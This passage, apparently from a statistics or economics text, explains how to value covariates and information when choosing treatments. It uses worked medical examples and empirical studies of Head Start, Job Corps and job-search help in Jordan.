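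Under the permissive rule, the committee may either learn or pay a small amount not to. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never requires anyone to avoid free evidence. The choices the committee might make after learning include the ones each member considers best given their own probability, and Good's theorem guarantees that those are at least as good as choosing now. They conclude that rational people may sometimes avoid free evidence but are never required to. This is weaker than Good's conclusion. Those who think it is always irrational to pay to avoid evidence can take the example as a reason to reject imprecise probabilities.

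### When observation changes what others do

Information can also do harm by changing how other people behave. The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave an example in 1971. Suppose everyone has $100 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $75, and utility is the square root of wealth. If everyone buys insurance at the fair price of $7.50, each person is certain to have $92.50, which gives a utility of 9.62. Now suppose a free public announcement reveals who will suffer the loss before anyone can buy insurance. Insurers will no longer cover those people at that price, and nobody else needs cover. People who know the announcement is coming, but not what it will reveal, therefore have an expected utility of .9 × 10 + .1 × 5 = 9.50, so they would all prefer that it not be made.

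Good's theorem does not apply here because the announcement removes an option, insurance at $7.50. If one person could learn privately whether they would suffer the loss, and the price stayed the same, they would buy insurance only if they were going to suffer it. Their expected utility would rise to 9.96. Information can thus benefit someone who receives it alone but harm everyone if they all receive it.

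A planner faces a related difficulty when people can alter a covariate to obtain a treatment. For example, people may work fewer hours to qualify for a benefit that depends on income. In the invented population, suppose patients without the marker want B because it is more pleasant to take. Suppose also that they can make their blood test positive by taking a substance that lowers their chance of recovery by 2 percentage points. If they expect the planner to give B to everyone who tests positive, they will all take the substance. Everyone then tests positive, so the planner learns nothing from the test and can do no better than to give everyone B. The recovery rate is .565, compared with .575 without the test.

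Ignoring the test by then does not help, because half of the patients have already taken the substance. A planner who could convincingly promise in advance to ignore the test would get back to .575, and one who could prevent tampering would reach .65. The guarantee therefore still holds for a planner who can commit to a rule before people respond to it and who takes their responses into account.

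## What makes a covariate valuable

The value of observing x is the best attainable mean outcome with x minus the best attainable mean outcome without it:

V(x) = E{max over t of E[y(t)|x]} − max over t of E[y(t)].

In the invented population, the value of observing the marker is .65 − .575 = .075, and the value of observing age is .60 − .575 = .025. If a planner already observes other covariates w, the value of adding x is the optimised mean with both minus the optimised mean with w alone.

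V(x) is also the most that Manski's planner should pay to observe x. If a recovery is worth $10,000, the marker's value of .075 means the planner should pay up to $750 per patient for the blood test, even though the result changes the treatment of only half the patients.

### Changing who gets what

With two treatments, the value of a covariate is the share of people whose treatment changes multiplied by their average gain from the change. A planner who observes neither covariate gives everyone B. A planner who observes the marker switches the half of the population without it to A, which raises their recovery rate from .50 to .65, so the marker's value is .5 × .15 = .075. A planner who observes age switches the old to A. They are also half of the population, but their recovery rate rises only from .45 to .50, so the value of age is .5 × .05 = .025.

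If one treatment is best for everyone, observing a covariate changes nobody's treatment and has no value, however much the size of the effect varies. A covariate is valuable only if one treatment is better for some patients and the alternative is better for the rest, which medical statisticians call a qualitative interaction. According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, two frequently used tests for such interactions are biased and not very powerful. A trial that fails to find one is therefore weak evidence that a covariate has no value.

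When a treatment helps two groups by different amounts, its cost can make it the best choice for only one of them. If B cost the equivalent of .20 of a recovery, young patients with the marker would still gain .30 − .20 = .10 from it, but old ones would lose .20 − .10 = .10. Observing age would then be worth .05 per patient with the marker.

The value of information also depends on what the planner can do with it. *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems* (2026) describes an experiment on where to station emergency medical services, which varied the budget and the distance a crew could cover. Changes in the input data often changed the plan and its coverage under some combinations of budget and distance, but made almost no difference under others, including one where coverage could still have been improved.

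### When effects follow a normal distribution

A finely graded covariate, or many covariates together, can produce a smooth range of effects. The average effect of B compared with A among people with covariates x is d(x) = E[y(B)|x] − E[y(A)|x]. Suppose d(x) is normally distributed across the population, with mean μ and standard deviation s.

If μ is positive or zero, a planner without covariates gives everyone B. A planner who sees x switches people to A when d(x) is negative, and each switch raises the expected outcome by −d(x). The value of x is the average of these gains over the whole population, counting zero for people who stay on B.

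1. Write d(x) = μ + sZ, where Z has a standard normal distribution with density φ and cumulative distribution function Φ. The planner switches the people for whom Z is below −μ/s.
2. The value is the integral of (−μ − sz)φ(z) over all z below −μ/s.
3. The term in μ contributes −μΦ(−μ/s), since Φ(−μ/s) is the share of people who switch.
4. The term in s contributes sφ(μ/s), because the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z).

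If μ is negative, the same steps apply with A and B exchanged. In general, therefore,

V = sφ(μ/s) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/s).

**Value of covariates when effects are normally distributed**

| Average effect, μ | Share who switch | Average gain per switch | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | .80s | .40s |
| s | 16% | .53s | .083s |
| 2s | 2.3% | .37s | .0085s |

If s is .10, observing x leads to about 40 more recoveries per 1,000 patients when the two drugs are equally good on average, about 8 more when B is better by .10, and fewer than 1 more when B is better by .20. Covariates are most valuable when the treatments are close on average, because many patients then switch treatments and gain more from switching.

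The standard deviation s covers only the variation in effects that the covariates predict, so better covariates give a larger s. If the drugs are equally good on average, doubling s doubles the value. If one drug is much better on average, weak covariates add almost no value, and doubling s much more than doubles it. For example, when μ is .20, doubling s from .10 to .20 raises the value from .00085 to .017, about twentyfold.

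The formula assumes that effects are normally distributed, and the value can differ for other distributions with the same μ and s. Suppose again that the mean effect is .20 and the standard deviation is .10, but half of the population gains .10 from B and the other half gains .30. Everyone should get B, so the value is zero. If instead about 5 per cent of people lose .22 from B and everyone else gains .22, the mean and standard deviation are the same but the value is .012, about 14 times the figure for the normal distribution. A covariate can therefore be valuable if it identifies a small group that the usual treatment harms badly.

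### Predicting outcomes and choosing treatments

A covariate can predict outcomes well and still be useless for choosing treatments. Suppose fit patients do better than unfit ones by the same amount whichever drug they take. Then E[y(t)|x] = E[y(t)] + h(x), where x is fitness and h(x) averages zero over the population. Adding h(x) to the mean under every treatment does not change which mean is highest, so

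E{max over t of E[y(t)|x]} = max over t of E[y(t)] + E[h(x)] = max over t of E[y(t)],

and fitness has no value to the planner.

In his 1999 working paper, Manski contrasts the planner's criterion with the one statisticians commonly use for prediction, which prefers the covariate that gives the smaller expected squared error. The two criteria can rank covariates in opposite orders. Suppose half of the invented patients are fit, and that under either drug the recovery rate is 15 percentage points above that drug's average for fit patients and 15 points below it for unfit ones. B then cures 72.5 per cent of fit patients and 42.5 per cent of unfit ones, while A cures 70 and 40 per cent.

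**Two covariates judged by prediction and by decision**

| Covariate | Fall in squared error under A | Fall in squared error under B | Value to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | .0225 | .0225 | 0 |
| Marker | .0100 | .0056 | .075 |

The marker is more useful than fitness for choosing a drug, because the best drug depends on the marker. Fitness predicts outcomes better under both drugs, but B is best for fit and unfit patients alike.

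In *Variable selection for estimating optimal treatment regimes with multiple treatments*, Fang and Liu (2026) call a covariate "prognostic" if it predicts the outcome and "prescriptive" if it modifies the effect of treatment. In one of their simulated populations, five covariates affect the outcome. Two of them add the same amount under all three treatments, so the best treatment depends only on the other three.

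*Developing a data-driven algorithm for guiding selection* makes the same distinction in a study of adolescent depression. The model predicts each patient's depression score after 12 weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, the drug fluoxetine or both, and the treatment with the best predicted score is the one to choose. Characteristics that affect the score equally under all three treatments make the predictions more accurate but are not needed to choose between them.

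Some researchers still judge a costly covariate only by how much it improves prediction. In *Is It Worth Collecting Additional Covariates?*, Zhang, Ma and Zhu (2026) propose measuring how much the covariate narrows a prediction interval, the range that contains a person's outcome with a given probability. They recommend collecting the covariate if the interval narrows by more than a threshold chosen to reflect the cost. Their examples include genetic tests for patients who need the anticoagulant warfarin and blood tests that predict glucose levels.

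This measure suits a doctor who wants to give a patient a more precise prognosis. It can mislead a planner choosing treatments, because a covariate that acts like fitness could narrow the intervals under every treatment without changing anyone's best treatment.

### Accuracy measures in medicine

In the earlier choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment, the better option depends only on whether the risk of illness is above or below 10 per cent. Consider patients with an 8 per cent risk, whose mean welfare under surveillance is .92. A test that splits them equally into groups with risks of 2 and 14 per cent leads the doctor to treat the higher-risk group aggressively, which raises that group's welfare from .86 to .90. The test is therefore worth .5 × .04 = .02. A test that splits them into groups with risks of 6 and 10 per cent is worth nothing, because surveillance remains a best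 choice for both.

A test that separates patients' risks more widely is not necessarily more valuable. One that splits patients with a 30 per cent risk into groups with risks of 12 and 48 per cent is also worthless, since both groups need aggressive treatment.

In his 2026 critique of clinical research, Manski argues that the usual measures of predictive accuracy have little to do with such decisions. Mean squared error, for example, treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If a patient's true risk is 12 per cent, a model that estimates 40 per cent has a squared error 87 times that of a model that estimates 9 per cent. Yet the first estimate leads to the right treatment, while the second leads to surveillance and lowers expected welfare by .02.

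Relative risk, the risk after a positive test divided by the risk after a negative one, has a similar defect. Manski compares a test for which these risks are .12 and .08 with another for which they are .00012 and .00008. Both have a relative risk of 1.5. If the threshold is 10 per cent and half of patients test positive, the first test is worth .01 and the second is worth nothing.

Researchers also describe tests by their sensitivity, the share of ill people who test positive, and their specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. Manski objects that a doctor knows the test result and wants the probability of illness, while these measures give the probability of the result given whether the patient is ill. He suggests researchers use them partly because they are easier to measure, since illness status may be known only for special groups of patients.

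A doctor who knows how common the illness is can use Bayes' theorem to convert sensitivity and specificity into the probability of illness given each test result. The table shows this for a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity in three groups of patients, again with a 10 per cent threshold for aggressive treatment.

**One test in three groups of patients**

| Risk before the test | Risk after a negative result | Risk after a positive result | Value of the test |
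|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 8% | 1.0% | 43.9% | .056 |
| 60% | 14.3% | 93.1% | 0 |

The test is equally sensitive and specific in all three groups, but only in the middle group can its result change the treatment.

Manski is most critical of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of ill people a test flags against the share of healthy people it flags as the cutoff for a positive result varies. He knows of no use of the curve that coherently informs clinical decisions. His criticism seems too strong for the curve itself, because a doctor who knows how common the illness is and how harmful each kind of error is can use the two shares to find the best cutoff.

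The criticism is more convincing for the area under the curve, a single number that researchers often report and that reflects neither. Tests P and Q, from the discussion of Blackwell's theorem, both have an area of .75, yet in each example there, one test was worth .25 per patient and the other nothing. Which test had value depended on which error did more harm.

### Covariates in combination

The value of observing two covariates together is not generally the sum of their separate values. In the invented population, the marker is worth .075 alone and age is worth .025 alone, but the two together are worth .075. Age adds nothing for a planner who already sees the marker, and the marker adds .05 for a planner who already sees age. The two covariates are substitutes, since each is worth less when the planner has the other.

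Age and the marker are substitutes even though the marker is equally common among young and old patients. Age is useful alone because old patients without the marker gain .20 from taking A instead of B, while those with it lose only .10, so A is better for the old on average. A planner who observes the marker can treat these two groups differently and does not need the average.

How much of the .075 is due to age therefore depends on the order in which the covariates are observed. A planner who observes age first would gain .025 from it, and one who observes it last would gain nothing. The average over the two orders is .0125, which is not the value of age to either planner.

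Covariates can also be complements, which are worth more together than separately. Imagine two gene variants, each carried by half of a population independently of the other. Drug A cures 50 per cent of patients whatever their genes. Drug B cures 35 per cent of patients who carry both variants and 70 per cent of everyone else.

**Recovery rates under drug B, compared with .50 under drug A**

| | Without second variant | With second variant |
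|---|---|---|
| Without first variant | .70 | .70 |
| With first variant | .70 | .35 |

A planner who sees neither variant gives everyone B, for a recovery rate of .6125. Testing for either variant alone changes nothing, because B still cures an average of 52.5 per cent of that variant's carriers. A planner who tests for both can give A to the quarter of patients who carry both, which raises the recovery rate by .0375, to .65. A researcher who added covariates one at a time, and stopped when no single addition helped, would miss this gain.

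Testing in sequence can lower the cost. If each test costs the equivalent of .02 of a recovery, giving everyone both tests costs .04 per patient, more than the .0375 they are worth. But patients without the first variant do not need the second test. Testing everyone for the first variant and only its carriers for the second leads to the same treatments and costs .02 + .5 × .02 = .03 per patient, so it is worth doing.

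*Balancing utility and cost in dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) studies planners who choose in this way both which covariates to collect and which treatments to give. Before the second of two treatments, the planner can choose further measurements based on the first treatment and what they have already observed. The method assumes that a measurement affects the patient only through the choice of treatment, which would not be true of a painful or risky test.

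Zhang and colleagues also let the decision to collect a covariate vary from person to person. They expect blood tests to improve predictions more for older or overweight people than for young adults of normal weight. A planner applying this idea would test only people for whom the expected gain from a better choice of treatment exceeds the cost of the test.

### The treatment a clinician would have chosen

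One covariate that is easy to collect is the treatment the clinician intends to give. *Improved bounds and inference on optimal regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) describes it as the decision-maker's answer when asked which treatment they would choose. In the earlier example of a doctor who guesses whether the marker is present, the best rule based on age and this intention was better than the best rule based on age alone. *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2022) explains when such an improvement is possible and how a planner can find the rule.

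The intention can have value only if clinicians respond to unrecorded information that is related to patients' outcomes, such as how frail a patient looks. This information can help the planner, although statisticians usually regard such unmeasured confounding as a nuisance because it biases comparisons between patients who received different treatments. Stensrud and colleagues add that if using the intention improves outcomes, it may be worth finding out what the clinicians are responding to and recording that directly.

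To find the rule, the planner can combine a randomised trial with records of usual care, in which doctors choose the treatment. In the example, the two sources would show these recovery rates.

**Recovery rates in the trial and under usual care**

| Age group | Everyone takes A | Everyone takes B | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | .60 | .70 | .69 |
| Old | .50 | .45 | .505 |

For old patients, usual care differs from giving everyone A only for those whom doctors put on B. Usual care has the higher recovery rate, so B must be better for those patients on average. Usual care also does better than giving everyone B, so A must be better for the patients whom doctors put on A. The planner should therefore follow the doctor's intention for all old patients. For young patients, usual care does better than giving everyone A but worse than giving everyone B. B is therefore better even for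 those whom doctors put on A, so the planner should give B to all young patients.

This reasoning requires the trial and the records to describe the same population, and it works only with two treatments. With three, usual care would give two groups of patients something other than A, so comparing it with giving everyone A could not separate the two groups.

If usual care does worse than either drug given to everyone, the planner should do the opposite of what the doctor intends. Stensrud and colleagues illustrate this with the nineteenth-century Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis. Women whose doctors expected complications went to elite teaching wards, where more of them died of puerperal fever because physicians came from autopsies with unwashed hands. The best rule based on intentions would have sent some of these women elsewhere. Handwashing was the better remedy, so finding that the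 best rule reverses clinicians' choices is also a reason to investigate why those choices do harm.

The intention can also settle a choice when the data don't show whether the average effect is positive or negative. Stensrud and colleagues use an experiment in Northern Sumatra that offered vitamin A for young children in randomly chosen villages. Some children who were offered the supplement didn't take it, and the data show only that giving it to every child would change the survival rate by between −19.5 and +0.5 percentage points. But children in the other villages could not get the supplement, so any difference in survival between the two sets of villages must come from the children who took it. For those children, the estimated effect is a gain of 0.32 points. The planner can therefore recommend the supplement to children who would take it if offered, without knowing whether it would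 help the rest.

Another of their examples shows that an intention and a second covariate can be complements. Suppose a doctor sends every patient to intensive care when beds are plentiful, but only the most severe cases when beds are scarce. The number of occupied beds is unrelated to how ill a new patient is, so it has no value alone. The doctor's decision to admit a patient is uninformative when beds are plentiful, but shows that the patient is severely ill when beds are scarce.

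Stensrud and colleagues applied the method to data on 13,011 patients from 48 British hospitals, about 86 per cent of whom survived for seven days. The estimated survival rate was 93 per cent under the best rule based on recorded covariates, 97 per cent under a rule that also used the doctor's decision, and 98 per cent with bed occupancy added. The 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from 40 to 100 per cent for the first rule and from 77 to 100 per cent for the other two, which is too wide to establish that using the doctor's decision improved survival.

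Ordinary trials rarely record which treatment the clinician would have chosen. Laurendeau and colleagues discuss a 630-patient trial of back pain treatments that recorded age, opioid use and depression but not the physician's recommendation. A trial can record this choice by asking the clinician to choose first and then randomly assigning the patient to one treatment, the other, or whichever the clinician chose.

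The rule remains valid only if clinicians keep forming their intentions in the same way. Stensrud and colleagues expect little change where the rule matches clinicians' choices, since the evidence has confirmed their judgement. Where the rule reverses their choices, clinicians who hear of the result may change their minds, and a planner who kept reversing their choices would then give patients the worse treatment. One remedy Stensrud and colleagues suggest is to ask clinicians what they would have chosen if they had not seen the results.

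## What covariates have been found to be worth

Researchers have estimated the gain from using covariates in medicine, education and job training. Their estimates range from no gain to savings of hundreds of millions of dollars, partly because the studies use different baselines. The value formula compares the best covariate-based rule with giving everyone the best single treatment. Some studies instead compare a covariate-based rule with treating nobody, which can make the gain look much larger.

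### Patients' preferences

Manski lists Phelps and Mushlin (1988) among the early formal analyses of how a doctor should choose treatment from a patient's probability of illness. The covariates in such problems are signs of disease. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, made a similar calculation for patients' preferences, which can change the best treatment just as a test result can. In the earlier choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment, a patient who minded the side effects more had a threshold of 20 per cent instead of 10.

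Basu and Meltzer's expected value of individualised care is the potential gain from telling physicians each patient's preferences, such as how much a side effect would reduce that patient's quality of life. They estimated this gain at about $70 million a year for 65-year-old prostate cancer patients in the United States, compared with $0.7 million a year for finding out which treatment is most cost-effective on average.

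The $70 million depends on physicians taking costs into account. Suppose treatment D costs $10,000 more than treatment C. Half of patients value D's extra benefits at $16,000 and the other half at $2,000, an average of $9,000. A planner who does not know patients' preferences gives everyone C. Learning their preferences lets the planner give D to the first half, for a net gain of .5 × $6,000 = $3,000 per patient. But if insurance covers the extra cost and physicians ignore it, everyone gets D whether or not the physician knows their preferences, so the information is worth nothing. Basu and Meltzer likewise found that ignoring costs almost eliminated the value of individualised care.

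The figure also depends on how much physicians already tailor care to their patients, because a physician who asks about preferences already achieves part of the gain. Basu and Meltzer say future studies should consider this existing tailoring.

*The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, which concerns glaucoma, concludes that the expected value of individualised care is most informative when it is close to zero, because a planner then knows that individualising care is not worth much expense. A high value only sets an upper limit on what to spend, and how to respond to it depends on the kind of characteristic involved.

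### When one treatment suits nearly everyone

*A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) estimates the value of covariates in four datasets. It uses the formula's definition of that value, except that the planner chooses from a limited set of rules.

**Estimated gain over the best single option**

| Data | People | Options | Gain | Standard error |
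|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job training, partly altered | 10,214 | Job Corps or no Job Corps | $10.10 a week | $2.77 |
| Chronic depression | 647 | Drug, psychotherapy or both | Not significant | – |
| Online courses | 199,517 | Behavioural prompts or none | 0.18 percentage points | 0.26 |
| Jokes | 48,447 | One of ten jokes | 0.134 points out of 5 | 0.021 |

The job-training figure comes from data that Li and Brunskill altered, so it does not measure what covariates are worth to Job Corps, a US programme for disadvantaged young people. An earlier study had found that most participants gained, while those aged 18 and 19 earned slightly less than the control group. To test their method, Li and Brunskill widened this gap by adding $30 to the weekly earnings of people that age in the control group and subtracting $5 from those in the Job Corps group. The result shows that the method can detect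 a gain of this size when one exists.

The depression data come from a trial that compared a drug (nefazodone), a form of psychotherapy, and the two combined. An earlier algorithm used 50 patient characteristics to choose among these treatments and recommended the combination for everyone. Li and Brunskill also found no evidence that tailoring treatment would help.

In the online courses, the aim was to get more students to finish, which only about 10 per cent do on average. Even with almost 200,000 students, the estimated gain from tailoring the prompts was too small to distinguish from zero.

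Covariates clearly helped in choosing which joke to give each person. The covariates were the person's ratings of 90 other jokes, which reveal a good deal about their sense of humour, and people differ in which joke they like best.

*Statistical test helps judge the value of personalization* (Stanford University, 2026) and *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) both stress that varied effects alone do not make tailoring worthwhile. Even after a null result, other covariates, or rules outside the set that Li and Brunskill considered, might do better.

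### Preschool and job training on a limited budget

*Using the MVPF to Allocate Treatment Under Imperfect Compliance and Supply-Side Constraints* (Dalla-Zuanna and Liu, 2025) studies the value of covariates under a limited budget, for Job Corps and for Head Start, a US preschool programme for children from poor families. It compares targeting with random assignment, which is a fair baseline because a planner with no covariates and too few places can do no better than a lottery if the programme helps on average.

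In a randomised experiment with 3,574 children, the offer of a Head Start place raised test scores after a year by .19 of a standard deviation. In another, with 11,094 young people, the offer of a Job Corps place raised weekly earnings four years later by $17.50, or 8.8 per cent. Dalla-Zuanna and Liu used data from both experiments and divided each population into groups by characteristics that an agency can easily observe, such as initial test scores. Head Start helped children with low initial scores more than those with high ones.

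As in the earlier example of intensive-care beds, they rank the groups by benefit per unit of cost, here the benefit per dollar of public spending, which economists call the marginal value of public funds. The cost of an offer depends on how people respond to it. About 80 per cent of the children offered a Head Start place took one, as did 14 per cent of the control group, who were not supposed to have access. About 19 per cent of children switched to Head Start from another childcare centre because of the offer. If public money was paying for the other centre, the government recovers part of the cost.

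With a tight budget, targeting could double the benefits of Head Start compared with random assignment. For Job Corps, offering places to the five highest-ranked groups would cost about $260 million, while random assignment would need about $681 million to produce the same benefits. Benefits under random assignment rise in proportion to spending, so targeting would produce about 2.6 times as much benefit as random assignment at the $260 million budget.

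The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, because the planner moves on to groups that gain less per dollar. Once the budget covers everyone, the covariates only help the planner exclude the few groups that the programme harms.

Dalla-Zuanna and Liu also considered a planner who divides one budget between Head Start and Job Corps. Head Start produces more benefit per dollar on average, but some Job Corps groups gain more per dollar than some Head Start groups, so the best plan funds both. Putting all the money into Head Start would be best only if the planner gave its participants at least 2.7 times as much weight as Job Corps participants.

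Many anti-poverty programmes select the poorest households instead of holding a lottery. *Targeting Impact Versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) uses a programme in Kenya to examine the choice between helping those in greatest need and helping those who would gain most. For an agency that already selects by need, the value of covariates that predict impact is how much they improve on that rule. This improvement is smaller than the improvement over a lottery if the poorest households gain more than average, and larger if they gain less.

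### Job-search help in Jordan

An experiment by Caria and colleagues in 2019 tested ways to help Syrian refugees and low-skilled Jordanians find work. Each of the 3,770 participants received a cash transfer worth about $92, interview preparation, help with planning their job search, or a control package of an information leaflet and less than $6. The experimenters gave each person a higher chance of getting the options that had so far worked best for similar people. The four covariates, which were nationality, sex, high-school education and whether the person had ever had a job, divided people into 16 groups.

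*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates how much the best covariate-based rule would raise employment compared with giving everyone the control package.

**Estimated gain in employment, in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals**

| Group | Six weeks | Two months | Four months |
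|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.26 (−1.98 to 2.51) | 2.09 (−1.53 to 5.71) | −0.07 (−2.65 to 2.50) |
| Jordanians | −0.05 (−2.99 to 2.90) | −1.76 (−6.14 to 2.62) | −2.46 (−5.51 to 0.60) |
| Syrians | 0.33 (−2.69 to 3.34) | 7.12 (1.25 to 12.99) | 3.36 (−0.74 to 7.46) |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that Syrians benefited from targeting at two months. The evidence is fairly weak, since the interval for that estimate is the only one of the nine that excludes zero.

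The 7.12 points also include the average effect of giving people more than the control package, so they are not the value of the covariates. At two months, cash was the most effective option in many of the groups. If it were best for every Syrian, the planner could get the whole gain by giving all of them cash, and sex, education and work history would add nothing.

The original study's method gives higher figures of 8.30 points for Syrians at two months and 4.42 points, instead of 2.09, for all participants. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that the figures differ because their own method tends to give low estimates in small samples, and because the original method assumes that every group has a single best treatment and may overstate the gain if some treatments tie.

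### Why estimated gains run high

A researcher who uses the same data to choose a rule and to evaluate it will tend to overestimate how well the best rule performs. Suppose two drugs both cure half of the patients in every group. In each group of a trial, one drug will usually appear better by chance. The researcher picks that drug and credits it with its observed cure rate, which is too high on average.

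This is Jensen's inequality again, applied to sampling error instead of covariates. Write m̂(t,x) for an unbiased estimate of E[y(t)|x]. Since the maximum is a convex function,

E[max over t of m̂(t,x)] ≥ max over t of E[y(t)|x].

The trial in the next table has 400 patients on each drug, divided evenly among the groups. If the two estimated rates in a group each have standard error s, the larger one exceeds the true rate by about 0.56s on average. Splitting the patients into more groups leaves fewer in each, which raises s.

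**Apparent value of covariates when both drugs cure half of every group**

| Number of groups | Patients per drug in each group | Average estimate of the best rule's recovery rate | Apparent value of covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | .514 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | .528 | .014 |
| 16 | 25 | .556 | .042 |

With 16 groups, a researcher would expect to report about 42 extra recoveries per 1,000 patients from covariates that are worth nothing. This false gain is larger when the covariates divide patients more finely.

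The estimated value of covariates can also be too low, because it is calculated by subtracting the estimated mean of the best single treatment, which tends to be too high when it is the larger of two noisy estimates. Suppose half of the patients have a marker. Drug B cures 80 per cent of them and drug A cures 50 per cent, while the rates are reversed among the other patients. Each drug then cures 65 per cent overall, and observing the marker is worth .15. A trial with 400 patients on each drug would almost always identify the better drug in each half, so the estimate for the covariate-based rule would be about right. But the larger of the two observed overall rates would average about .663, so the estimated value would average about .137.

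Whitehouse and colleagues measured the upward bias in a simulation based on real ratings of jokes. The treatments were five jokes and an exact duplicate of one of them, included so that the best rule would not be unique. The true gain was 2.197, but using all the data both to choose the rule and to evaluate it gave average estimates between 2.46 and 3.73. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true gain in only about 2 to 10 per cent of runs. Larger samples, up to 20,000, did not solve the problem.

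The Head Start and Job Corps figures may have the same bias. If a researcher ranks groups by estimated effect and then adds up the estimates for the top groups, some of the apparent gain is due to luck.

### Evaluating a rule on new data

The simplest remedy is to choose the rule with half the data and evaluate it on the other half. Luck in the first half then has no effect on the evaluation. For the two equally good drugs, the estimated value of covariates would average zero however many groups there were. The estimate of the best rule's value tends to be slightly low, because a rule chosen from half the data is usually not quite the best.

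Whether tailoring treatment appears to help can depend heavily on how the researcher splits the data. When Li and Brunskill split the depression data at random 100 times, this simple method found a significant benefit from tailoring in 8 per cent of the splits. With the altered Job Corps data, it failed to find one in 11 per cent. A researcher who tried several splits could report whichever result looked best.

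Li and Brunskill's method repeatedly shuffles the data, splits them into six parts, and averages the results over the splits. It uses three parts to choose the covariate-based rule and the best single treatment, others to model outcomes, and another for the evaluation. The parts then swap roles, so every person contributes to every step. The method's guarantee against false positives assumes that there is only one best single treatment. That assumption fails in the marker example, where the two drugs tie overall although the covariate is very valuable.

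Whitehouse and colleagues allow for ties. Their method goes through the data in the order people joined the experiment, using the earlier participants to choose a rule and the later ones to evaluate it. In the Jordan study, they used about the first 20 per cent of the data to choose an initial rule and then updated it every day. Early rules are based on little data and may be poor, which helps to explain the negative estimates in the table. The true gain from the best rule can hardly be negative, because a rule could give the control package to almost everyone.

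A planner deciding whether to develop a covariate-based rule may only need to know that the gain is above some minimum. Ponomarev and Semenova (2024), in *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning*, note that the mean outcome of any rule is a lower bound on that of the best rule. A simple rule that is slightly worse than the best can give a more useful bound if researchers can estimate its mean more precisely. In one of their examples, treating everyone is slightly worse than the best rule, but outcomes vary much less with treatment than without it, so a trial can estimate the mean outcome of treating everyone with much less error.

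One proposal combines the bounds from several simple rules. In the US job-training experiment used to illustrate it, the estimated effect of training is not statistically significant for most levels of education, so near-ties between treatment and no treatment are common.

Uncertainty about who should be treated affects estimates of the gain less than estimates of the share of people who should be treated. Chen, Chen and Gao (2025) show in *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* that the error in the estimated welfare of the best rule can shrink at the usual rate, halving when the sample quadruples, while the error in the estimated share shrinks more slowly. People near the boundary between treatment and no treatment gain or lose almost nothing from being on the wrong side, but each of them still counts towards the share. The result requires the treatment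 effect to pass through zero as the covariates change, and not to stay at zero for a sizeable group.

### A better covariate or more capacity

An agency that can't treat everyone can spend money to learn more about who needs treatment or to treat more people. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2024) compares these two options.

Suppose individual treatment effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the planner can treat a share α of the population. The planner's covariates explain a share γ² of the variance in effects. If the planner treats the people with the highest predicted effects, the average gain over the whole population is

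γσφ(z),

where φ is the standard normal density and z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Better covariates raise γ, while more capacity raises α and lowers z.

Suppose a planner can treat 5 per cent of a population of one million, σ is .10 of a recovery, and the covariates explain 9 per cent of the variance, so γ is .30. Treating those with the highest predicted effects produces about 3,090 extra recoveries. Raising capacity from 5 to 6 per cent adds about 480 more, while raising γ from .30 to .31 adds about 100. The planner should therefore pay for the better covariates only if they cost less than about a fifth as much as the 10,000 extra places.

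Perdomo's general result is that the gain from a small increase in α, divided by the gain from an equal increase in γ, is γ/α. This gives 6 for the example, compared with the 4.6 calculated directly. The formula is most accurate when capacity is very small. When the outcome is either success or failure, such as finding a job, Perdomo's ratio is larger still:

√(1 − γ²) / α^(1/(1 − γ²)),

where γ² is now the share of variance explained in an underlying score that determines success. With the same values of γ and α, this is about 26.

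Adding places is therefore often the better investment when few people can be treated and the agency already has a rough idea of who would gain. If the planner has no useful covariates, γ/α is zero, so a first, crude predictor can still be very valuable. This fits the Job Corps estimates, in which simple groupings achieved the same benefit as an extra $421 million of spending would have under random assignment.

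The conclusion also depends on how scarce the treatment is. If the planner in the example could already treat 40 per cent of the population, the predicted effect of treating the next people in line would be close to zero. A small increase in γ would then add about five times as many recoveries as an equal increase in α.

Perdomo limits the result to treatments that help most people, to planners who know the costs of both options, and to cases where the statistical model is right. The ranking can reverse when a treatment harms many people. In the earlier example of a planner who sees age and has 250 doses of B, observing the marker raises the recovery rate from .575 to .625. Doubling the supply to 500 doses raises it only to .60, because half of the young patients who get B do better on A.

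### Race in clinical risk models

The dispute over race in medicine is partly about how much is gained by using race as a covariate. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani rely on a guarantee that using it cannot lower mean welfare when doctors know patients' risks, but the gain can be close to zero. It was small in the diabetes model of Coots, Linn and colleagues.

One should expect a small gain if race changes the decision only for patients near a treatment threshold. In the earlier choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment, with a threshold of 10 per cent, suppose a tenth of patients have an estimated risk of 9 per cent when the doctor ignores race. Taking race into account shows that 30 per cent of them have a risk of 12 per cent, while the others have a risk of about 7.7 per cent. The higher-risk patients switch to aggressive treatment, and their welfare rises from .88 to .90.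 If race changes nobody else's treatment, the average gain over all patients is .1 × .3 × .02 = .0006. The patients who switch gain .02 each, more than 30 times the average, which is a reason not to dismiss the gain.

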